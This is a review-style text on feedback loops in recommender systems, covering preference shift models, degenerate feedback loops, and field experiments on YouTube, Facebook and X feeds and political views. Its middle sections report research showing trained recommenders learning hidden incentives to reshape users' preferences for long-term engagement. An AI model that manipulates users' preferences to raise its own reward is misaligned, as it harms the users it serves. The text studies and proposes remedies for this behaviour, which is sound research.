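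Delay can make a runaway loop look stable at first. Suppose revenue depends equally on current and previous advertising, so that θ(t+1) = 1 + 0.55θ(t) + 0.55θ(t−1). If the shop has not advertised before, its first three models are 0, 1 and 1.55. The second increase is 0.55 times the first, which suggests a gain of 0.55. But the two effects add up to a gain of 1.1, so advertising eventually grows by about 7% a round.

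Several models can also run away together even if none would alone, because the gains of loops that share an output add up. For instance, two lenders with the same customers might each be able to retrain safely only while the other keeps its model fixed. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which all the models converge to a unique equilibrium. For a single model, the condition reduces to ε < γ/β. Checking it requires knowing how each model affects the data that the others use, and competing lenders would have little reason to share that information. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for randomised models also covers several models at once and responses that depend on every model deployed so far.

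The effects of past recommendations can also build up in the users themselves. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises slightly after each click and falls slightly each time the user sees the item and does not click. Adding random noise to the user's interests did not stop the runaway feedback, but occasional resets, in which the user loses interest and starts afresh, limited it. If interest grows by 0.005 per step on average and resets with a probability of 1% per step, their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5 for average interest, on a scale where interests start between −1 and 1. With a reset probability of 0.1%, the limit is about 5.

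Interest also grew, though more slowly, when the recommender chose items at random and learned nothing. In this simulation the user's own response closes a feedback loop, so exploration by the recommender can slow the growth but not stop it. Khritankov and Pilkevich assumed the rates at which interest grows and resets, and left estimating them from real behaviour to future work.

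## Recommendations that change what users want

A preference shift occurs when the items a system shows a user change what that user wants. Whether this has happened is rarely obvious from a recommender's logs. For example, a listener might play three jazz tracks a week when she joins a music service and thirty a week six months later. She may have liked jazz all along and played more of it because the service learned to offer it. Or she may have heard no jazz before joining and discovered a taste that a friend's record collection would have revealed just as quickly. Her preferences have shifted only if months of listening taught her to like music she would once have skipped.

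Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out how hard it is to know whether a recommender system has learned its users' preferences or changed them. On a music service, the share of offered tracks that a listener plays is better evidence than the number of plays. If the service went from offering her 5 jazz tracks a week to offering 50, and she played 60% of them both times, her taste need not have changed. A rise from 20% to 60% would suggest that she had discovered she liked jazz or that her preferences had shifted, but only if the tracks were comparable, because a service that gets better at picking jazz she likes will raise her play rate without changing her taste. The rise should level off after a few tracks if it comes from discovery and continue with exposure if it comes from a preference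 shift, although a slow discovery would still look the same as a quick shift.

Lasting changes in users' behaviour can also come from changes in the recommender's model of their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign increased engagement with the platform even after it ended. The researchers identify a mechanism in which the recommender updated its estimates of users' tastes from their behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. They argue that the pattern across content categories and users helps to distinguish this mechanism from persuasion or novelty. An analyst who saw only the rise in engagement could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed people's preferences.

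### Interest that moves with each recommendation

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat a user's interest in an item as a quantity that changes whenever the system shows the item. In their simulation, a user with interest μ clicks with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

so an interest of zero means a click half the time. As in Khritankov and Pilkevich's simulation, a click then raises μ slightly and a showing without a click lowers it, here by the same amount, δ. The average change per showing is δ(2p − 1), which is positive for anyone who clicks more than half the time.

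With δ = 0.01, and ignoring chance, a user who starts by clicking on 62% of showings would reach 95% after about 430 showings, and one who starts at 38% would fall to 5% after the same number. When interest is close to zero, each showing multiplies it by about 1 + δ/2, so the loop gain is 1.005, just enough for runaway.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, towards strong liking or strong dislike. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item. The conditions are roughly that interest tends to rise when it is high and fall when it is low, and that each change is limited in size.

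The simulation draws δ at random for each item, from −0.01 to 0.01. When δ is negative, each click makes the user slightly less interested, so the feedback is negative and interest stays close to zero. By Jiang and colleagues' own equation, interest runs to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, about half of them, although they state that it does so for every item.

Negative feedback of this kind resembles boredom. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) cite evidence that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations, and contrast this with the reinforcing loop in their own model. Real users probably respond in both ways, and which response is stronger may depend on the product and on how often the system makes similar recommendations.

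### Why accuracy can speed up the drift

In the main simulation, a recommender showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. One version was given the user's exact interests and always showed the top five items. Users clicked on those items, which raised their interest further and kept the same items on top. This version showed each of the five items 5,000 times, while a random recommender showed each item about 250 times. If every item had the same positive δ, Jiang and colleagues' approximate formulas imply that the accurate recommender would eventually move the user's interests about 4.5 times as fast as the random one. Two algorithms that learned the user's interests, and explored while doing so, fell in between.

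Two recommenders caused faster degeneration than the perfectly accurate one. The first ranked items by δ, which determines how fast interest in them can change. The second was the accurate recommender with a little noise added, which surfaced items that were more habit-forming than the user's first favourites. More noise slowed degeneration again. The argument that perfect accuracy causes the fastest degeneration therefore depends on Jiang and colleagues' stated assumption that the items with the fastest-growing interest must eventually become the user's favourites.

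Two proposed remedies are continuous random exploration and a growing pool of candidates. Exploration limits repetition, but with a fixed pool it only slows the drift in users' interests. Over 10,000 steps with 100 items, even a random recommender showing five items per step would show each one about 500 times. If the pool grew with the square root of time, to 600 items, it would show each original item about 130 times. If five new items arrived at every step, it would show each original item about six times.

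Adding new items does not help if the system never recommends them. In the simulations, the accurate recommender caused degeneration at every rate of catalogue growth because new items could not outrank the old favourites. Relying on new items also assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. A music service receives new tracks every day but seldom a new genre, so if each jazz track raises interest in jazz as a whole, adding more jazz will not stop the loop.

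### Slight drift and rising ratings

Researchers at Facebook studied a similar loop in 2021. Their recommender picks items at random but favours those with high predicted scores, and their users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that do not. They found that even with slight drift, preferences never settle without intervention from outside the loop. This effect, which they call preference amplification, was stronger when the recommender's choices were less random. Problematic content could also spread in a user's recommendations even when it made up only a small part of the catalogue, provided the user had some initial liking for it.

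Facebook also ran an experiment on a large video recommender. It lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. The recommender had evidently been showing them so many that even engagement suffered. The result fits the theory of amplification, but it does not show that the users' preferences had shifted. Engagement would also have risen if their preferences had stayed the same and the recommender had been overestimating them.

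Dean and Morgenstern's model shows why rising ratings are weak evidence of good recommendations. They represent a taste and an item as arrows of equal length, and measure liking by the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. When someone consumes an item she likes, her taste turns towards it, and when she dislikes the item, her taste turns away. If θ is the angle and η the strength of the effect, then repeating one item that she likes even slightly gives

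tan θ(t) = tan θ(0)/(1 + η)^t

With η = 0.1, a listener's liking for jazz rises from 0.1 to above 0.9 after 32 tracks. A service can therefore raise her ratings by picking almost anything she does not dislike and playing it repeatedly, even if the first track matched her taste poorly.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore give the recommender a different goal, to keep preferences close to where they started. Their algorithm mixes items whose effects on preferences cancel. For someone whose taste lies between folk and rock, it could alternate the two instead of settling on one. This requires a varied enough catalogue and knowledge of the user's initial taste. They give conditions under which the service can infer that initial taste from the user's reactions, even though each recommendation also shifts the user's taste.

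### When a system gains by changing its users

In these models the drift is accidental, because the recommender shows what the user likes now and her taste moves as a side effect. Training can also reward the change itself. Suppose a listener plays 5 tracks a day from a pop playlist and 2 a day from a jazz one, but after ten days of jazz she would play 9 jazz tracks a day. A system trained to maximise today's plays will choose pop every day. Over 30 days, pop yields 150 plays and jazz yields 10 × 2 + 20 × 9 = 200, so training a system to maximise the month's total rewards changing her taste, whether or not she wants it to change. Jazz yields more plays than pop over any period of 18 days or more.

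*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour, as in performative prediction. In a recommender, it can happen because individual users' interests change or because some kinds of user leave and others replace them. Either change can make later clicks easier to predict.

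Krueger and colleagues call the incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve the system's score but the training method does not lead the system to learn it. Training on immediate results is a common way to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this incentive stays hidden when engineers add a second layer of training.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions based on the prisoner's dilemma. "Defect" earned half a point more than "cooperate" at the current step but reduced the next step's reward by one point. Always defecting earned −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earned 0. The learner's training counted only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperating would mean it had started giving up immediate reward to improve its future conditions. A recommender that did this could give up immediate reward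 to make its users more profitable later.

Ordinary training almost always produced the intended short-sighted behaviour. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their learning settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The score used to select learners includes the benefits of their earlier actions, so those that happen to cooperate tend to be copied, even though no individual learner's training rewards cooperation. Q-learning, which lacks this second layer, also failed to produce the short-sighted behaviour in three of five runs. It didn't separate the effects of its current and previous actions, because those actions were usually the same.

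Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing a topic always raised a user's interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Because a more accurate recommender might change users more regardless of how it was trained, the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training still caused more change, but below that level it caused less. The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase them, but not how much change occurs on a real platform.

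Their proposed fix moves each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any investment it makes. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level in most settings. It did not work in the news recommender, and they concluded that such systems need other remedies.

### Estimating a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that platforms predict how a new recommender would change what its users want before they deploy it. Engineers train a model on logs of what users saw and chose, and the model estimates each user's current preferences. To check the model, they use an assumed rule to convert those preferences into choices, which they compare with the choices in the logs. They can then simulate the same users under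 a recommender that nobody has used yet.

Deciding which shifts are harmful is harder. Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe" courses that preferences might take and penalise departures from them. One is no change, and another is the course preferences would take under random recommendations, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, the system's score combines how well its recommendations suit the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and those she would have had under random recommendations.

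The method was tested on simulated users. The table gives the scores of three recommenders, each trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how those users' preferences change.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
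| Trained on long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender engaged users most by moving them to preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but a business might not accept it.

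A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users, and the method was less reliable with that model. For a long-term recommender trained without the penalty, the learned model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three scores, when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could have helped a platform choose between the two, but it badly understated how harmful the worse one was. The researchers also made simulated users more predictable in some parts of the range of preferences, so that a recommender would benefit from changing users. Random recommendations are also an imperfect baseline because they can shift interests, as they do in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

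### A listener who learns to love jazz

Suppose plays measure how much the listener in the earlier example likes the music. She would come to play 9 jazz tracks a day, and suppose that once she loves jazz, pop would be worth only 3 a day to her. A month of pop is worth 150 and a month of jazz 60 by her earlier preferences, while jazz is worth 270 and pop 90 by her later ones. Both before and after the change, she prefers the music she already likes, so the service cannot decide which to recommend by asking which month she would prefer.

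*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of judging such a change. They give different answers for this listener, assuming she would have stayed with pop if left alone.

| Preferences that decide | Should the service lead her to jazz? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to please |
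| Those she has at the end | Yes | Approves manipulation if it leaves her satisfied |
| Those she has at the start | No | Can lock in a taste she might have outgrown |
| Those she would have developed without the service | No | Rules out improvements she would not have reached alone |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the service does not alter them | No | May leave the service almost nothing to do |
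| Those she has now, counting only the next step | No | Still permits clickbait, which pays at once |
| One set that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must accept the change | No | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a system by a user's initial preferences does not reward it for changing them, but it can favor outcomes the user would hate. Carroll and colleagues give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

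The two methods that justify the change in the jazz example would also justify much worse changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it has at least three steps to make up the initial loss. The calculation has the same form as the one for jazz, so people who welcome one change and object to the other must be relying on something the scores don't measure, such as whether the new belief is true or whether the person agreed to the process.

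Ashton and Franklin would add the user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that gradually changed his taste would benefit him. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. They criticise the 2022 penalty because it depends only on what caused a shift, not on whether the user welcomes it. People also care about how their preferences change, and usually accept a change they chose more readily than one someone else engineered.

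Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users first, much as a film classification warns viewers about what they are about to see. The music service could tell the listener that a playlist is meant to get her into jazz and let her decline. To do this, the service would have to predict the effect of its recommendations, which is the difficult part of the 2022 method. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could influence people's meta-preferences instead, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. The listener may also have no view on whether she wants to like jazz. It would still be better to ask her on the first day than on the tenth, when her answer might already reflect the jazz she had heard.

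## Field evidence on feeds and political views

In a 2018 *New York Times* article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos, from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, treat her article as one of the clearest statements of a common belief about feeds. According to this belief, when someone watches a partisan video, the recommender counts this as a sign of interest and offers a stronger one, which changes what the viewer believes and wants to watch next.

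For this loop to run, the recommendations have to become more extreme in response to what she watches, she has to choose the more extreme ones, and watching them has to change her views. The loop gain is the product of the strengths of these links, so if any link is close to zero, the others would have to be enormous for her views to run away. Researchers have mostly tested the links separately, so a study of what YouTube recommends may provide no evidence about what people believe.

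Liu and colleagues also distinguish a filter bubble, in which a feed mostly offers content the user already agrees with, from a rabbit hole, in which that content becomes more extreme over time. A filter bubble could maintain someone's views for years without making them more extreme.

### Early audits and YouTube's 2019 changes

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and traced nearly six million people who commented on them. As Liu and colleagues recount, people who commented on the milder channels of the online right were more likely to comment later on the more extreme "alt-right" ones. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones, though the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. Recommendations could have led viewers to more extreme material, or people whose views were already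 hardening could have sought it out.

Ledwich and Zaitsev came to nearly the opposite conclusion from about 800 political channels. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they found YouTube's recommender favoured mainstream media and politically neutral content over radical content. Neither audit observed recommendations tailored to a viewer's history, so neither showed how YouTube responds to a regular viewer, and the supposed loop depends on that response.

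In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender and claimed that this reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. If that is roughly right, the early audits and the later experiments studied quite different systems. Outside researchers cannot recreate the old system, so the claim that YouTube radicalised people before 2019 may never be properly tested.

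### Bots that copied real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked what real viewers would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. In 93 of them, most of the news viewing was far-right, and in the other 32 it was almost all centrist.

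For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then copied the real viewer for another 60 videos, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the home page at random.

On average, all three accounts watched less partisan videos than the real viewer had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. It stayed about the same over the 60 videos. A rabbit hole would have led the accounts that followed recommendations to more extreme videos, narrowing the gap. A further test with far-left histories gave similar results.

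However, a bot that picks videos at random can make a recommender look more moderate than it is for real users. Suppose the sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right. A viewer who wants far-right videos can choose one every time, while the bot picks one a tenth of the time. The bot's viewing would be far more moderate than the viewer's, even though YouTube recommended everything the viewer watched. This objection applies less to the bot that always took the top recommendation, which also ended up with more moderate videos than the real viewer.

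The difference in benchmarks may also explain an apparent conflict with Haroon and colleagues (2023), who used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Recommendations can be partisan but still less partisan than what the viewer would have chosen. Haroon and colleagues also found that the recommendations became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed them.

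Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the bots and the real viewers to the viewers' own preferences. But those viewers had been using YouTube for months or years, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their preferences. The bots had no preferences that a video could change, so the experiment shows what YouTube recommends to someone with a given history but not how the person acquired that history.

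In another experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switched to videos from a centrist one. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those for a centrist, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The home page changed more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 centrist ones. YouTube therefore adjusts fairly quickly once someone's viewing changes, though a real viewer, unlike the bots, has to want to make that change.

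The researchers also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They do not think this changed YouTube's responses much, but they could not rule it out.

### Opinions after 23 minutes of video

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations affect beliefs on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from a list of four, watching up to five in total. Some participants got lists in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just watched, while others got an even split. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it.

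Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often from slanted lists than from balanced ones, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Clicking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so participants watched more one-sided videos mostly because the lists contained more of them.

Their opinions hardly changed. On an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving up one level on every five-point question. Both exceptions came from the same minimum-wage experiment. The other experiment on that topic did not reproduce them, but it had fewer participants, so a small real effect remains possible.

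The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by assigning participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. The videos became steadily more extreme for some participants and stayed equally extreme for others, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative series, which suggests that the survey could detect persuasion.

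The four experiments recruited 8,883 people, and the first three could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. But the average session lasted only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues note that this is long for persuasion research, where the median exposure in studies they reviewed was 101 seconds. It is still very short for a feedback loop. A shift of 0.01 per session would have gone unnoticed but would add up to 0.2 over 20 sessions if none of it faded. The website also did not use each person's viewing history beyond the last video, so it could not learn what persuaded them.

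### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran a much longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, they recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys. They left a random group on the usual algorithmic feed and gave the others a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first.

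IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a research summary from George Washington University, reports that people on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

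Joshua Tucker, one of those researchers, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the result might have been different if the experiment had lasted two years instead of three months, or if it had not taken place during the election, when people were also getting political information from television and radio. The participants had also already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment measured what happened when they lost the algorithm, not when they first got it. Running the experiment for longer would not necessarily fix this limitation.

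### Switching it on and off on X

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, recorded which feed each person was using, and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer.

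Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. About half of each group switched feeds and the other half stayed. The table gives the effect of switching in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. On the political questions, positive values are shifts toward conservative views or, on Ukraine, pro-Kremlin views.

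| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

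A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But they did not change their party allegiance, and their affective polarization (hostility to the other party compared with their own) did not detectably change.

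A small sample cannot explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because that half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other half. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the combined questions. A full reversal would have been −0.12, far outside that range.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

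The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence political views, but it does not show the step-by-step escalation that Tufekci described. A single survey at the end of seven weeks cannot show whether opinions were still moving or had settled. A conservative shift on these questions also does not mean that people became more extreme, since someone could move from a liberal position to a moderate one.

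### Follow lists as memory

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to compare the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative accounts, particularly those of activists. People who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this explains why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. If so, this would be a case of hysteresis, because the algorithm's effect on the follow list remains after the algorithm is switched off.

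Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows 100 accounts, 5 of them activists. She switches to the algorithmic feed and follows 15 more activists she finds there. If she switches back, 20 of the 115 accounts in her chronological feed will be activists. Now suppose a man has used the algorithmic feed for years and already follows 40 activists. An experiment moves him and others like him to the chronological feed and compares them with similar people who stay on the algorithmic feed. Both groups follow about 40 activists, so their views may differ very little, even if the algorithm led them to those activists.

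The extension provided a more direct check because it recorded what participants would see on the chronological feed, whichever feed they were using. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had started on the chronological feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts if they had returned to it than people who had never switched. The estimate is imprecise because only 599 participants from both halves of the experiment ran the extension at the end. There was no such difference at the start of the study, which is consistent with the new follows having caused it.

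New follows probably explain only part of the change in opinion. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The algorithm also put conservative posts into people's feeds, and some of those posts may have persuaded them. An opinion can outlast the post that prompted it, so hysteresis could occur in people's opinions as well as in their follow lists, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

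It also compares different kinds of people, because those who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they like to have over what they read. Perhaps the algorithm has a stronger effect on people who avoid it than on people who accept the default.

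A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed, then switch it off for a random half of them after seven weeks. If that half kept their new opinions and follows, the case for hysteresis would no longer depend on comparing two self-selected groups.

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support, because leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also cuts people off from friends and groups and frees up their time, so these effects may have little to do with the accounts they followed.

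### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) left X's algorithm running but changed the position of particular posts. The experiment lasted ten days and involved 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to check each participant's feed for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and then moved posts that expressed at least four of them.

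An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without changes, one experiment moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for a week, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. The other added more of these posts and raised exposure by 23%.

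Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in US affective polarization. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, so chance is a less likely explanation.

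Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. This reduces the risk that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiment measures only one part of the loop, how posts affect feelings. Whether X's algorithm would then promote more hostile posts depends on how people engage with them. Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. An algorithm that favours engagement might therefore increase hostile content by promoting political posts in general, without favouring hostile ones over moderate ones.

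### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and period | Change | Duration | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | YouTube-like site, 2021–2024 | More one-sided or increasingly extreme videos | 23 minutes on average | Little or no change in policy views |
| Meta and academics | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off | Three months | No detectable change |
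| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | Conservative shift when switched on, none when switched off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | One week | Feelings towards the other party cooled or warmed |

The Meta and X experiments both switched off an algorithm that people were already using, and neither found that this had a political effect. Only the X experiment also switched an algorithm on, which did have a political effect, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Switching on Facebook's algorithm might have the same effect, but X differs in ways that could matter. People are more likely to use X for politics than other social networks, and its owner's preferences partly determine what its algorithm promotes. Gauthier and colleagues say that other platforms need switch-on experiments too.

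Duration may explain why the results differed between the YouTube-like site and X, since small effects have far more time to build up over seven weeks than over 23 minutes. The questions may also matter, because Liu and colleagues asked about a single long-running policy debate, while Gauthier and colleagues included current events on which people may have had less settled views. No experiment has varied the length of exposure while keeping the platform and the questions the same, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

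On the same platform, affective polarization changed in a one-week experiment in 2024 but not in a seven-week experiment in 2023. Duration cannot explain this difference, which is more likely due to how each experiment changed the feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts in 2024, whereas turning on the whole algorithm in 2023 brought more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and those changes may have offset one another. The 2024 participants were also in the middle of a presidential campaign and answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. A later survey, after participants had gone back to their normal feeds, would show whether the change in feeling lasts.

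## Engagement ranking and documented harm to users

A feed can make people angrier or more miserable without changing their political views. The evidence of this harm comes from experiments, leaked company documents, an inquest, court cases and regulators' accusations. Much of it shows that people saw harmful material, but that exposure is part of a feedback loop only if their reactions lead the system to show more of the material or other people to write more of it.

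### What people engage with and what they want

Suppose 8 in 100 readers would reply to an insulting post and 2 in 100 would reply to a recipe, but when asked which they want more of, 10 choose the insult and 60 choose the recipe. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies puts the insult first, because it counts angry and grateful replies equally. The replies then become training data and confirm the prediction. The ranking ignores what readers want, because the platform constantly records replies but seldom asks readers about their preferences.

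Engagement ranking can give people what they want or conflict with it. Some readers may follow angry accounts because they like angry posts, and the ranking then serves them well. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by asking 806 US Twitter users about their own feeds. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each participant, covering the page while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, about 20 in total, mixed in random order.

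The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the writer, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | 0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | 0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 |
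| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so time spent is a poor measure of whether people want the political tweets they are shown.

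In early 2023, the increase in anger was largest among political tweets, so a general boost to political content can't fully explain it. In contrast, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no extra engagement in 2024, but they measured antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility, not anger, and X may have changed its algorithm in between.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from the other side became rarer. A feed based on what people ask for could therefore be both calmer and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile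 ones, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

The third feed is a best case for stated preferences, because it used people's answers about tweets they had already read. A platform would have to predict those answers for tweets nobody has rated. But it would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, which might include civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

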